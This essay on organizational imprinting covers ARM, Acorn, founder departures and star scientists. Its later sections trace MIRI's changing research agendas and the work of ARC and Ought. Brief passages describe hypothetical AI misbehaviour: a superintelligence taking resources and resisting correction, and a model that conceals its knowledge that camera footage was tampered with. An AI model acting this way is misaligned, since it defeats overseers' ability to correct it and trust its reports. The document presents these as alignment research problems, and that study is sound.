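The wording of the purpose matters as much as its duration. A charter that commits a hospital to treating tuberculosis with rest and mountain air ties it to a method antibiotics made obsolete. If the charter had instead called for the best available treatment, the hospital could have switched to antibiotics. But the broader wording protects donors less, because a later board can close the mountain hospital they paid for and still comply with the charter.

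## How imprints weaken, are replaced or are reinterpreted

A hospital that replaces rest and mountain air with antibiotics abandons its founder's method but keeps the purpose. Whether its founding imprint has survived depends on whether a researcher measures the method or the purpose. An organization can also keep the method and change the reason for it, or keep only the founder's words.

### What can happen to an imprint

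Imagine a charity whose founder insisted that volunteers visit every prisoner in the county once a month. Thirty years later, that imprint could have met any of five fates:

| Fate | What the charity does thirty years later |
|---|---|
| It fades | Visits have become rare, though nobody decided to end them |
| It persists | Volunteers still visit every prisoner once a month |
| It grows stronger | Volunteers visit every week, and the charity has dropped its other work |
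| A later imprint overlays it | Volunteers still visit, but a legal service that a new director started in a crisis now takes most of the budget |
| It keeps its name but not its content | The annual report still counts "visits", but most of them are letters |

Counting visits would show whether the practice had faded, persisted or grown, but it would miss the legal service. Anyone relying on the annual report would also mistake the letters for visits.

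An imprint can fade because people pass it on imperfectly. If each generation of volunteers teaches a founding practice, such as making visits, to 90 percent of the next, only 59 percent still follow it after five generations. Imperfect transmission does not explain why a practice would grow. Visits might increase because they attract donors who then pay for more visits, in which case the imprint has started a self-reinforcing path.

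Marquis and Tilcsik argue in their 2013 review that major transitions open new sensitive periods, during which a later imprint can form. Tilcsik describes the same process in individuals in *How does your early career imprint shape your future success?* Starting a new kind of job temporarily "unfreezes" a person's routines, and after a while the new habits become fixed.

Researchers can test this argument if they decide in advance which events count as transitions. Suppose an organization made ten lasting changes in forty years, and new leaders or owners arrived in four of those years. If transitions made no difference, about one of the ten changes would fall in those four years. If six did, that would be good evidence that transitions matter.

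Marquis and Tilcsik also distinguish between why a feature arose and what it is useful for now. Two examples are American banks' skill at running distant offices, which they later used in acquisitions, and the low-power computer chip that made the British company ARM successful.

### ARM and the company it came from

ARM began inside Acorn Computers, a Cambridge company that made a microcomputer for the BBC's computer literacy series. *Continuity and Change in a Spin-Off Venture* (Ferriani, Garnsey and Lorenzoni, 2012) traces what ARM took from Acorn and what it left behind. The study draws on more than 30 interviews. Its research on Acorn began in the late 1980s, before ARM existed, so ARM's success could not have influenced the earliest accounts.

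In 1983 Acorn set up a small team to design a new processor. The engineers chose a reduced instruction set (RISC), which handles only the most common instructions and so allows a simpler chip. To save money, they wanted a plastic package instead of a ceramic one. Plastic limited how much power the chip could use, so they kept its consumption as low as possible. They weren't thinking of portable devices, but low power later helped sell the design to makers of mobile phones.

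Acorn received the first chips in 1985, just as it ran out of money. A third of its Christmas stock was still unsold that January, it cut its staff from 450 to 250, and the Italian company Olivetti bought most of its shares. Other computer makers did not want to depend on a processor that a competitor controlled, so in November 1990 ARM became a separate company, a joint venture with Apple and the chipmaker VLSI, staffed by 12 Acorn engineers.

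At first they planned to do for outside customers what they had done within Acorn. The plan changed under a new chief executive, Robin Saxby, who had spent 12 years at Motorola and wanted to make ARM's design a global standard:

| | Acorn | ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Design style | Simple, cheap and economical | The same |
| What it sold | Computers | Licenses to use its chip designs |
| Standards | Its own proprietary system | A design for many manufacturers to share |
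| Patents | None | Filed from early on |
| Source of new ideas | Mostly its own engineers | Its engineers, licensees and customers |

Ferriani and colleagues call this "reimprinting" and give three reasons for it. First, Acorn's failure made the engineers question its habits. Tudor Brown, one of ARM's founders, said the main lesson was that even very good technology is useless by itself. Second, newcomers such as Saxby and Apple had the power to change ARM's direction. Third, customers taught ARM things Acorn had never learned. When Nokia complained that programs for the chip took up too much memory, for example, ARM compressed the most common instructions to half their length.

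The company may have turned to licensing as much from necessity as from what its engineers had learned at Acorn. A chip factory cost $2 billion to $3 billion, so a company with 12 engineers could not have copied the big chipmakers, whatever it thought of Acorn. It could still have designed chips and paid another company to make them, as other small firms did. Licensing also wasn't entirely new to the engineers, because Acorn had already licensed the design to VLSI.

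A parent firm's failure does not usually help the firms that come out of it. Ferriani and colleagues cite Damon Phillips's study of Silicon Valley law firms, in which new firms that arose from failing ones were more likely to fail. More than thirty start-ups trace their origins to Acorn, and ARM is the most successful. Comparing ARM with the others would show whether the start-ups that dropped Acorn's habits did better.

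The ARM case is also weaker evidence that an existing organization can change its imprint, because Acorn did not change in this way and eventually closed. ARM could choose its product, customers and patent policy together without first winding down a computer business. But people starting again can also recreate an old model, as the Zeiss managers who moved west after 1945 largely did. Those managers had left a successful firm, while ARM's engineers had seen Acorn nearly collapse.

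### When the founders leave early

New leaders can also alter an imprint without starting a new organization. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, conducted an ethnography, a study based on close observation, of a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. They describe three processes:

1. **Reinforcement.** The founders' imprint was passed on from below, by the venture's members.
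2. **Reforming.** After the founding period, the venture began to acquire a new imprint as the original one was reworked.
3. **Coupling.** The venture was also re-imprinted by a process that, as its name suggests, joined the original imprint to new elements.

De Cuyper and colleagues call the result a "sedimented imprint", by analogy with layers of rock. The original imprint remained in the venture, but it served a different function and appeared in a different way.

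An imaginary café shows how an imprint could be reinterpreted. Its founders hire former prisoners because they believe everyone deserves a second chance, and after the founders leave, the staff insist on continuing. A new director agrees but turns the jobs into a one-year training course, which qualifies the café for a government grant. The café still hires former prisoners, but hiring them now also brings in money for the rent. If the grant ended, the director and the staff might disagree about whether to keep hiring former prisoners.

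The venture is a useful case because its founders left early, so their continued control cannot explain the persistence. In the Stanford project, by contrast, much of the persistence in employment models came from firms whose founders were still in charge. As at Zeiss, the test would be stronger after the employees who remembered the founders had also left.

It is also unclear how much an imprint can change and still count as the same one. If its purpose and outward form can both change, a determined researcher could find a trace of the founders in almost anything. Researchers could check by giving outsiders the founding documents of ten similar ventures, along with anonymous descriptions of how each works today, and asking them to match each venture's documents to its description. Guessing would produce one correct match on average. If the outsiders got six or seven right, something recognizable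 must have lasted.

### Retelling the founder's story

Leaders who want to change a founding principle often have to persuade people who are loyal to it. In *Managing history*, Sinha, Jaskiewicz and colleagues (2020) studied this at the Gallagher Group, a New Zealand company known for its electric fences. According to Telfer School of Management's *Rewriting history to adapt during challenging times*, one question behind the research was how managers can adapt without betraying their company's founding principles.

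Sinha and colleagues assume that an organization carries several imprints at once. They call the imprints they studied "strategic guideposts" and found that the company used stories about its past to reprioritize some and modify others.

Changing the priority of a founder's principles is easy to confuse with changing their meaning. Suppose a founder was known for both thrift and invention, and a later manager wants to build an expensive laboratory. The manager could change the priority by retelling the story of the founder's first invention and arguing that invention always came first. Or the manager could change the meaning of thrift by arguing that, for the founder, it meant buying things that last, so a good laboratory is thrifty. Either way, the company makes a decision the founder might have rejected, and employees can still feel that they are following the founder.

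Having several founding principles makes a company more flexible than having one. It also makes the imprint harder to study, because managers may have used the official history to help change it. Comparing versions of that history written before and after the company planned the laboratory could show whether the new emphasis helped cause the change or only justified it.

Such stories may sometimes fail, because employees who know the founder's history well may notice the changes. Companies have little reason to publicize these failures.

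### When the same imprint helps and then hurts

An imprint can also stay the same while its effect on performance reverses. Tilcsik found this using personnel records and interviews from two information technology consulting companies. According to the University of Toronto's summary, *Best job performance comes from match between first and later work experiences* (2015), employees performed better when current economic conditions at work resembled those in which they had started.

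People who join in lean times may learn to extend projects when there is little new work, but struggle to keep up in a boom. Those who join in a boom may have the opposite problem. Tilcsik (2012), in *Remembrance of Things Past*, calls the match between early experience and present conditions "fit", and applies the same idea to a newcomer's first position in the network of working relationships.

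Some invented scores show why this produces what Tilcsik calls a "curse of extremes". Suppose 20 percent of years are lean, 60 percent are normal and 20 percent are booms. An employee scores 100 when conditions match those at hiring and loses 10 points for each step away from them:

| Joined in | Lean year | Normal year | Boom year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean times | 100 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
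| Normal times | 90 | 100 | 90 | 96 |
| A boom | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 |

People who joined in normal times do best overall because normal years are the most common. If 60 percent of years were booms, 20 percent lean and 20 percent normal, those who joined in a boom would do best, averaging 94.

The averages also hide the imprint. People hired in lean times and people hired in booms both average 90, so a study that compared only the averages would find no effect of hiring conditions, even though the two groups are 20 points apart in every lean year and every boom.

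Fit is hard to explain by companies hiring better people in some years, because better people should do better in all conditions. However, a company might hire fast workers in a boom and patient ones in a slump, in which case fit would reflect whom it chose rather than what they learned. The results are less likely to depend on badly matched employees leaving, because the two companies had good employee retention.

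Tilcsik studied individuals, but the same logic could apply to organizations. If the effect of founding conditions on a firm's survival disappears after five years, the imprint may have faded, or the firm may still have it but be in a market where it no longer affects survival. If the old conditions returned, the effect would return only in the second case.

### What happens to a field when its leading scientist dies

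The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests this idea on a large scale, using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. All were still active in research when they died, at a median age of 61. Of these scientists, 41 percent died suddenly and 51 percent died after a long illness.

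To define each scientist's subfields, Azoulay and colleagues took articles from the five years before the death on which the scientist was last author, a position life scientists normally reserve for the head of the laboratory. A search algorithm then found other articles on the same topics without using citations or co-authorship. This produced 3,076 narrow subfields, averaging about 76 articles each by the year of the death. The researchers compared them with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive, and left out the stars' own articles.

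After a star scientist died, former co-authors published fewer articles in the star's subfield, while other scientists published markedly more. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that these other scientists' output rose by an average of 8.6 percent relative to comparison subfields. In the raw data, activity was declining in both sets of subfields by then, but less steeply where the star had died.

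Co-authors had produced only about 11 percent of the articles before the death, so their output would have had to fall by about 70 percent to offset an 8.6 percent increase among everyone else.

The new articles came mainly from scientists from other fields, not from the star's established competitors. They drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. This suggests that the newcomers brought useful ideas, though citations measure attention as well as quality.

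Few of the stars seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Fewer than 1 percent sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure, since they mostly entered fields where the star had been especially accomplished. The star's former collaborators could still discourage newcomers. Entry was weaker where they held influential positions, and there were signs that it was also weaker where they formed a close-knit group.

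An organization may not renew itself after its founder is gone the way a scientific field can after a leading scientist dies. A field can change without anyone in it changing their mind, because outsiders can enter it with a laboratory and a grant and do not need a job offer from the dead scientist's colleagues. An organization's newcomers have to be hired, often by people the founder chose, and they work within its existing budget and routines.

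A star scientist's collaborators are the closest equivalent to an organization, and they published less after the star died. Similarly, research on start-ups found that firms shrank and became less likely to change after a founder died. The outsiders who revive a scientific field are more like new firms entering a market than new managers at an old firm.

The deterrent effect may transfer more directly. Employees may hesitate to criticize a famous founder's strategy even if the founder would never punish them for it. This is difficult to test in companies because founders usually have formal power as well as prestige. It would be easier to test where investors have replaced a founder who then stays on as an adviser, because the founder keeps the prestige after losing much of the power.

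Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending their results to scientific fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or particle physics, where a few huge teams share expensive equipment. They could identify only authors who worked at American medical schools or had grants from the National Institutes of Health, so a co-author at a company or a foreign university would not have counted as a collaborator.

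## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its changes of agenda

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. It matters most for superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, because people might be unable to correct such a system once it is running.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, was one of the first organizations to work on this problem. It has changed its research agenda several times, while its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has stayed throughout. MIRI has published its reasons for most of these changes. These accounts are unusually frank, but MIRI's leaders wrote them, sometimes years later, so they are better evidence of what the leaders thought than of why events happened.

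### An institute to build superintelligence

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organization in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so a superintelligent machine would be good without anyone having to make it so.

They also thought delay was dangerous. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, written shortly before the founding, calls nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and argues that AI has to come first. The plan was to write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed people. A later essay, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes his forecasts from the period. He expected a nanotechnology war before 2015,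 and in 2000 he thought the institute would build its AI in five to twenty years, probably eight to ten.

Yudkowsky abandoned the premise about morality first, as a result of his own reasoning rather than any experiment. In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design an AI with benevolent goals. At that stage, Yudkowsky treated safety as a precaution in case he was wrong about morality, and he still expected to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. In late 2002, he concluded that his 1997 proposals would have been disastrous. He admits in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that he had failed to update his views for six years. The institute turned to alignment around 2003.

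Yudkowsky no longer thought that just any superintelligence would be acceptable, but he still thought the institute might build one. Until 2006, the institute's tax forms described its mission as creating a friendly, self-improving AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky was more flexible in the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), where he said the work didn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement". But he had little hope of handing safety results to a careless project at the last minute.

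In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), the computer scientist Wei Dai argues that the plan was bad even given what was known at the time. In his view, a small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden safety problem, so only a reckless team would ever switch the AI on. Dai also thinks the plan encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. He had already suggested in 2004 that the institute put more effort into publicizing the dangers and study ways to raise human intelligence.

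One commenter replied that the plan was indeed very bad but every alternative looked worse. Another, who had spent years around MIRI's researchers, remembered the aim as solving alignment and building up a research field, not building the AI. A third recalled a deliberate switch around 2016, from designing an AI that would pursue humanity's deepest interests to designing a limited one that would only stabilize the world. Because these recollections differ so much, nobody can say exactly when MIRI gave up the idea of building the AI itself.

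### The mathematical agenda

From 2006 to 2012 the institute spent much of its effort on outreach, including annual conferences called Singularity Summits. In 2013, under executive director Luke Muehlhauser, it took its present name and turned to mathematics. MIRI announced the resulting research agenda in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014), with six supporting papers on particular problems.

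*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from the premise that superintelligence would be dangerous by default. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so an AI would have reason to take resources that people need and to resist correction. Testing cannot rule this out, because a system may find strategies in the real world that never came up in the tests. The paper describes a program meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

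Their second premise was that theory could and should come first, which they illustrated with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that examines the tree of all possible moves and works backward from the results. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea explains what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for intelligence in general, and expected it to help whether superintelligence arrived in ten years or a hundred.

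One of their problems was logical uncertainty. Suppose someone has the complete plans of an elaborate machine that drops a ball into either a left or a right chute. The plans determine the result, but working it out would take weeks, so a sensible person might give each chute a probability of 50 percent. Standard probability theory forbids this, because one of its rules is:

If A implies B, then P(B) ≥ P(A)

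Let A be "the machine has this design" and B be "the ball lands in the left chute", and suppose the design does lead to the left chute. The person is certain of A, so P(A) is 1, which means P(B) must also be 1. In effect, the theory assumes that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. An AI would face the same difficulty when predicting the behavior of any program, including a more intelligent successor it was thinking of building. MIRI wanted rules for assigning sensible probabilities before the calculation is finished.

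Its researchers had found such rules by 2016, in a theory called logical induction. The agenda could therefore produce results, though people building AI did not use them and MIRI did not expect them to. Nate Soares, who became executive director in 2015, described the agenda's purpose as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense.

A reader of MIRI's announcement doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought the two would have to develop together. The agenda was most vulnerable on this point, because if other people built powerful AI by different methods first, the theory might come too late or not apply.

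### Research behind closed doors

In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that about half of the institute's research time would go to a second agenda, on aligning systems that learn from data. MIRI (2016) named Jessica Taylor as the agenda's leader. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) reports that the institute cut back this work during 2017 because it seemed less tractable than the other agendas.

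MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explains that senior staff had also come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, sooner than they previously had. That year MIRI started another line of research, based on ideas from Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein. Soares described its main themes in *2018 Update* (2018). Most modern AI learns by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a system to reduce its errors, and the result is hard to understand. MIRI wanted to find a different foundation for AI that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start. The premise was that MIRI could find one before someone else built AGI by ordinary methods.

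MIRI kept most of this research private. Soares argued that a deep idea about safe AI might also help people build dangerous AI, and that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this in advance. Writing up half-formed ideas also took time. Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to get outside criticism, attract researchers and persuade donors, and thought MIRI would have to accept most of these drawbacks.

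Secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing which ideas MIRI tried, or when they began to fail. In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the research "to die soon". In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

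At the same time, some of MIRI's staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments. But many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory, and MIRI's leaders thought their next direction was unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

### From research to public warning

For the next two years MIRI looked for a better plan without settling on one. Two developments in 2023 changed its leaders' minds. OpenAI's GPT-4 was more capable than some of them had expected, and the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders had thought possible. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* that March, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training large new models, was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

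MIRI had considered an international halt less likely than a technical solution, but it reversed this ranking and began to build up its work on policy and communication. It announced the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the new top priority as "broad public communication and policy change".

In 2018 Soares had insisted that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone and would leave outreach to others. Even so, the new strategy was partly a return to the institute's practice before 2013, though MIRI now addressed governments and the general public instead of mostly technical people who might join the research.

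In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. By the end of that year, MIRI (2025) had a communications team of about seven people and a governance team drafting an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. In mid-2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy, in the hope of reaching people who don't yet worry about extinction. As of September 2026, MIRI's latest items include a memo on China's willingness to negotiate over AI and an offer of 1,000 free electronic copies of the book.

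### How quickly MIRI changed course

| Plan | Premise that weakened | Evidence against it | When MIRI said so | When MIRI acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build superintelligence quickly (2000) | Intelligence brings morality | Yudkowsky's own reasoning, 2001–02 | Yudkowsky's account of 2008 | Around 2003 |
| Mathematical agenda (2014) | The theory will be ready in time | Faster progress in AI | 2017, when it shortened its forecasts | 2016–17, by moving some of its effort |
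| Machine-learning agenda (2016) | The problems are tractable | Research seemed less tractable than other work | November 2018 | 2017 |
| New foundations for AI (2017) | MIRI can find them in time | Disappointing results by December 2019 | December 2020 | 2020 |
| Alignment research as top priority | A halt is less likely than a technical solution | Public reaction in early 2023 | January 2024 | 2023 |

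The delay is easiest to measure for the 2017 research. MIRI abandoned it a year after publicly admitting disappointment, and 25 months after Soares wrote that nobody expected it to end soon. At the founding, about a year and a half passed between Yudkowsky's first design for a benevolent AI and his full change of mind. MIRI responded to the events of 2023 within the year, but it announced its new priority three years after declaring its main research a failure.

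The delay for the mathematical agenda cannot be measured, because MIRI did not declare the agenda a failure when it moved effort elsewhere. In 2018 Soares still called the agenda's problems a major focus. The other figures are minimums, since they start when MIRI's leaders acknowledged the evidence, which may have been available earlier.

MIRI cut back the machine-learning agenda, the one closest to mainstream AI, within 17 months of announcing it, sooner than it cut back any other agenda. The research that replaced it came from Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein, and Soares wrote that anyone who wasn't excited by the earlier mathematics probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. This suggests that the leaders' taste in research outlasted particular agendas. But MIRI's stated reason could also be correct, because a staff chosen for its interest in pure theory might well have made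 slower progress on machine learning.

### Who left and who joined

MIRI selected researchers in the way that Benjamin Schneider expected to make a workforce resemble its founders. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI used to require an extremely close match in research taste, and that many of its staff had backgrounds in fundamental physics or an interest in formal logic.

MIRI's 2017 research needed more engineers, so the institute relaxed the requirement. In that year's fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) explained its plan to hire software engineers. It aimed to add ten researchers in 2018 and 2019 but had gained only two by late 2018. The team was largest in 2020, when the institute spent $7.7 million. After the main research project failed, spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

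When MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, it promoted its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, to chief executive. According to MIRI's announcement, Soares became president and kept his seat on the board, while Bourgon did not have one. MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart to manage its research. At least one staff member disagreed with the new priority and argued that research was still what MIRI did best. Since the change, MIRI has hired mainly for communication and governance.

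MIRI thus changed its staff, output and audience within a few years, but its most influential people stayed. Yudkowsky has been there for 26 years, and Soares has helped set the direction since the 2014 agenda. This limits what the case can show about imprinting, because whatever has lasted at MIRI may depend on the two of them and not yet be part of the organization. The same limit applies to the Stanford project's firms whose founders were still in charge.

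### Whether donors followed

MIRI had enough money to change its research agenda before it knew what its donors thought. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. This money and more received in 2021 let it go six years without a fundraiser. It could not have done so if the grants had been restricted to its old research.

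By late 2025 MIRI wanted $16 million in reserve, enough for two years, and expected to have $10 million, so it set out to raise $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI said it didn't know how many past funders would support its new work. Some readers of its 2025 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum had doubts, and one asked why a donor should prefer MIRI to other groups that had also changed strategy.

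MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. MIRI had also missed its target in 2016, while it was still a research institute, when it raised $589,248 of $750,000.

MIRI calls the 2025 result its strongest ever, but this depends on counting the matching money. Donors themselves gave $1.8 million, compared with at least $2.2 million in 2017. That year, 358 donors helped raise $2.5 million, of which at most $300,000 was matching money (MIRI, 2017). Cryptocurrency prices may explain part of the difference, since many MIRI donors hold cryptocurrency, and prices were booming in 2017 and falling in late 2025.

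The 2025 donors divide as follows, with the amounts calculated from MIRI's percentages:

| | Donors | Share of donations | Amount | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | $1.12 million | $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | $0.68 million | $3,500 |

More than half the donors to the 2025 fundraiser were new, but the returning ones gave most of the money. Most earlier supporters seem not to have come back. The 2018 fundraiser had 345 donors, according to MIRI (2018), so even if all 155 returning donors in 2025 had taken part in it, 55 percent of the 2018 group did not give again. Many people stop giving to any charity over seven years, so this doesn't mean they disliked the new strategy. Some major donors stayed, including the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson, whom MIRI introduced as a major new donor in 2016 and who is also on its list for 2025.

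Two gifts in early 2026 came to almost four times what the fundraiser had raised. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI says the new money roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz's fortune had also financed Open Philanthropy, which by June 2022 had given MIRI almost $15 million, according to the EA Forum. If his gift counts as coming from an earlier source, at least 78 percent of the $16.3 million from the fundraiser and the two gifts came from people or funders with a previous connection to MIRI.

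The largest funders followed MIRI only about three years after it began to change, so their gifts cannot explain why it changed. Those gifts may now help to keep the new strategy in place.

### A lasting belief

MIRI's leaders have believed since about 2003 that superintelligence would be fatal by default, and they have kept this belief through every later change of agenda. It isn't an imprint of the founding, because in 2000 the founders believed nearly the opposite. If it is an imprint at all, the sensitive period came two or three years later, when Yudkowsky changed his mind.

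The conviction that superintelligence will decide humanity's future does go back to 2000, and so does the preference for argument from first principles. Yudkowsky relied on such argument both when he concluded that intelligence would bring morality and when he later rejected that conclusion. The 2014 agenda argued from the nature of goals to the danger of AI. In 2018 Soares acknowledged that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from practical demonstrations. The 2025 book extrapolates from current methods of building AI to human extinction. MIRI's governance work, such as studying how to monitor computer chips, is a partial exception.

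The belief that catastrophe is the default outcome could have lasted because MIRI's leaders protected it from contrary evidence. When their research failed, they abandoned their method but remained just as pessimistic about everyone else's proposals. They later cited the field's slow progress as a reason to think that nobody would solve alignment in time, but the failure of one small team with unusual methods is weak evidence for this. For example, if there was initially an even chance that somebody could solve alignment in time, and a team like MIRI's would fail 80 percent of the time if it was possible and 95 percent of the time if it was not, the team's failure would raise the probability that nobody can solve it in time from 50 to only 54 percent. MIRI's leaders also rely on their judgment that most other alignment research avoids the hardest problems, but that judgment depends on the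 same theoretical view of what those problems are.

The more favorable reading is that the belief was correct and only the response to it had to change. MIRI's strategy assumed that superintelligence is dangerous, that research could make it safe in time, and that governments would not stop it. Slow research is evidence against the second assumption, and the public reaction of 2023 is evidence against the third, but neither is much evidence about the first. An organization merely attached to its past would probably have kept doing the mathematics, which its researchers enjoyed and had joined to do. Yudkowsky had also shown in 2002 that he could abandon a belief he had built an institute on.

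MIRI's record on its methods fits the favorable reading better. MIRI gave up its main research project, said publicly that the project had failed and took up work it had rejected five years earlier. The record cannot show whether the belief itself is correct, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Seeing whether the belief survives after Yudkowsky and Soares leave would not help much either, because MIRI now hires people to warn the public about superintelligence, and most applicants will already hold the belief. MIRI's leaders could provide better evidence by saying in advance which research results would make them less pessimistic, so that others could check whether they changed their minds when those results arrived.

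## Other alignment organizations founded around one agenda

Eliezer Yudkowsky never left MIRI, so its history cannot show what happens to an alignment agenda when its founder leaves. This section compares four other cases: the Alignment Research Center, Ought, the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Safeguarded AI, a program run by a British government agency. In three of them the person leading the research stepped back, and Ought nearly ceased to exist. The four are useful to compare because they took different paths, but they may not be typical.

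### Explaining neural networks

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after running a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. According to METR's short biography *Paul Christiano*, ARC also incubated a project for testing AI systems, which became the separate organization METR. The theoretical research stayed at ARC.

The first well-known problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked on was how to get an AI to report what it knows. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) explains this with a model that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict a picture in which everything looks fine, even though it contains information that the picture is false. ARC wanted a way to make the model reveal that information.

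ARC's researchers came to think the answer was to explain how a network produces its behavior. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes a plan to find such explanations during training, use them to predict what the model will do in new situations, and then train it against any bad behavior predicted. The plan assumes that every surprising result of a computation has a reason that someone could in principle find, an idea that ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to state formally. Christiano thinks this is very likely true. The plan also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

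Early tests were discouraging. ARC tried to estimate how often a language model would produce a very rare output. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, writes in *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options* that the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. The summary of a talk on this work, *Low probability estimation*, is slightly more positive, since methods that used the model's internals still beat naive sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

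In 2025 ARC also adopted the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at predicting what a network will do. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so someone running the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ tries to see it once. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million tries.

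The best result so far came in May 2026. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. For a network with n units per layer, one run takes about n² steps. The squared error of an average falls in proportion to the number of runs, so getting it down to ε² takes about 1/ε² runs:

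Time for sampling ≈ n²/ε²

Time for ARC's best method ≈ n/ε²

The method uses averages, variances and similar quantities to describe the distribution of activity in the first layer, then calculates how each later layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. The formula holds for a fixed number of layers and when the permitted error is small enough. In experiments with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

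These networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing. The second premise concerns trained networks, which contain structure that somebody has to find before the method can use it. According to a staff member's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this kind. ARC has mostly postponed an older goal, detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

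So ARC kept its premises and changed its targets. It is a poor test of whether an agenda can outlast its founder, because Christiano was only partly absent. He became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, and returned to ARC as executive director only in August 2026. But he was a senior author of the May 2026 paper, with an ARC address, and Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from late 2023 to early 2025, spent much of that time questioning him about the agenda. His attention is divided again. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September that he was joining the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit.

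### Splitting hard questions into small ones

Ought was a nonprofit built around "factored cognition", the idea that people can answer a hard question by dividing it into small ones, without anyone needing to see the whole problem. If the question is whether a drug works, for example, one person might list the trials, another might check whether each trial assigned patients at random, and a third might compare the results.

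The idea matters for alignment because people may be unable to judge a very capable AI's answer but could perhaps check each small step that led to it. Ought called this supervising the process instead of the outcome. Ought's central premise was that hard thinking can be divided into such steps without losing something that only a person looking at the whole would notice.

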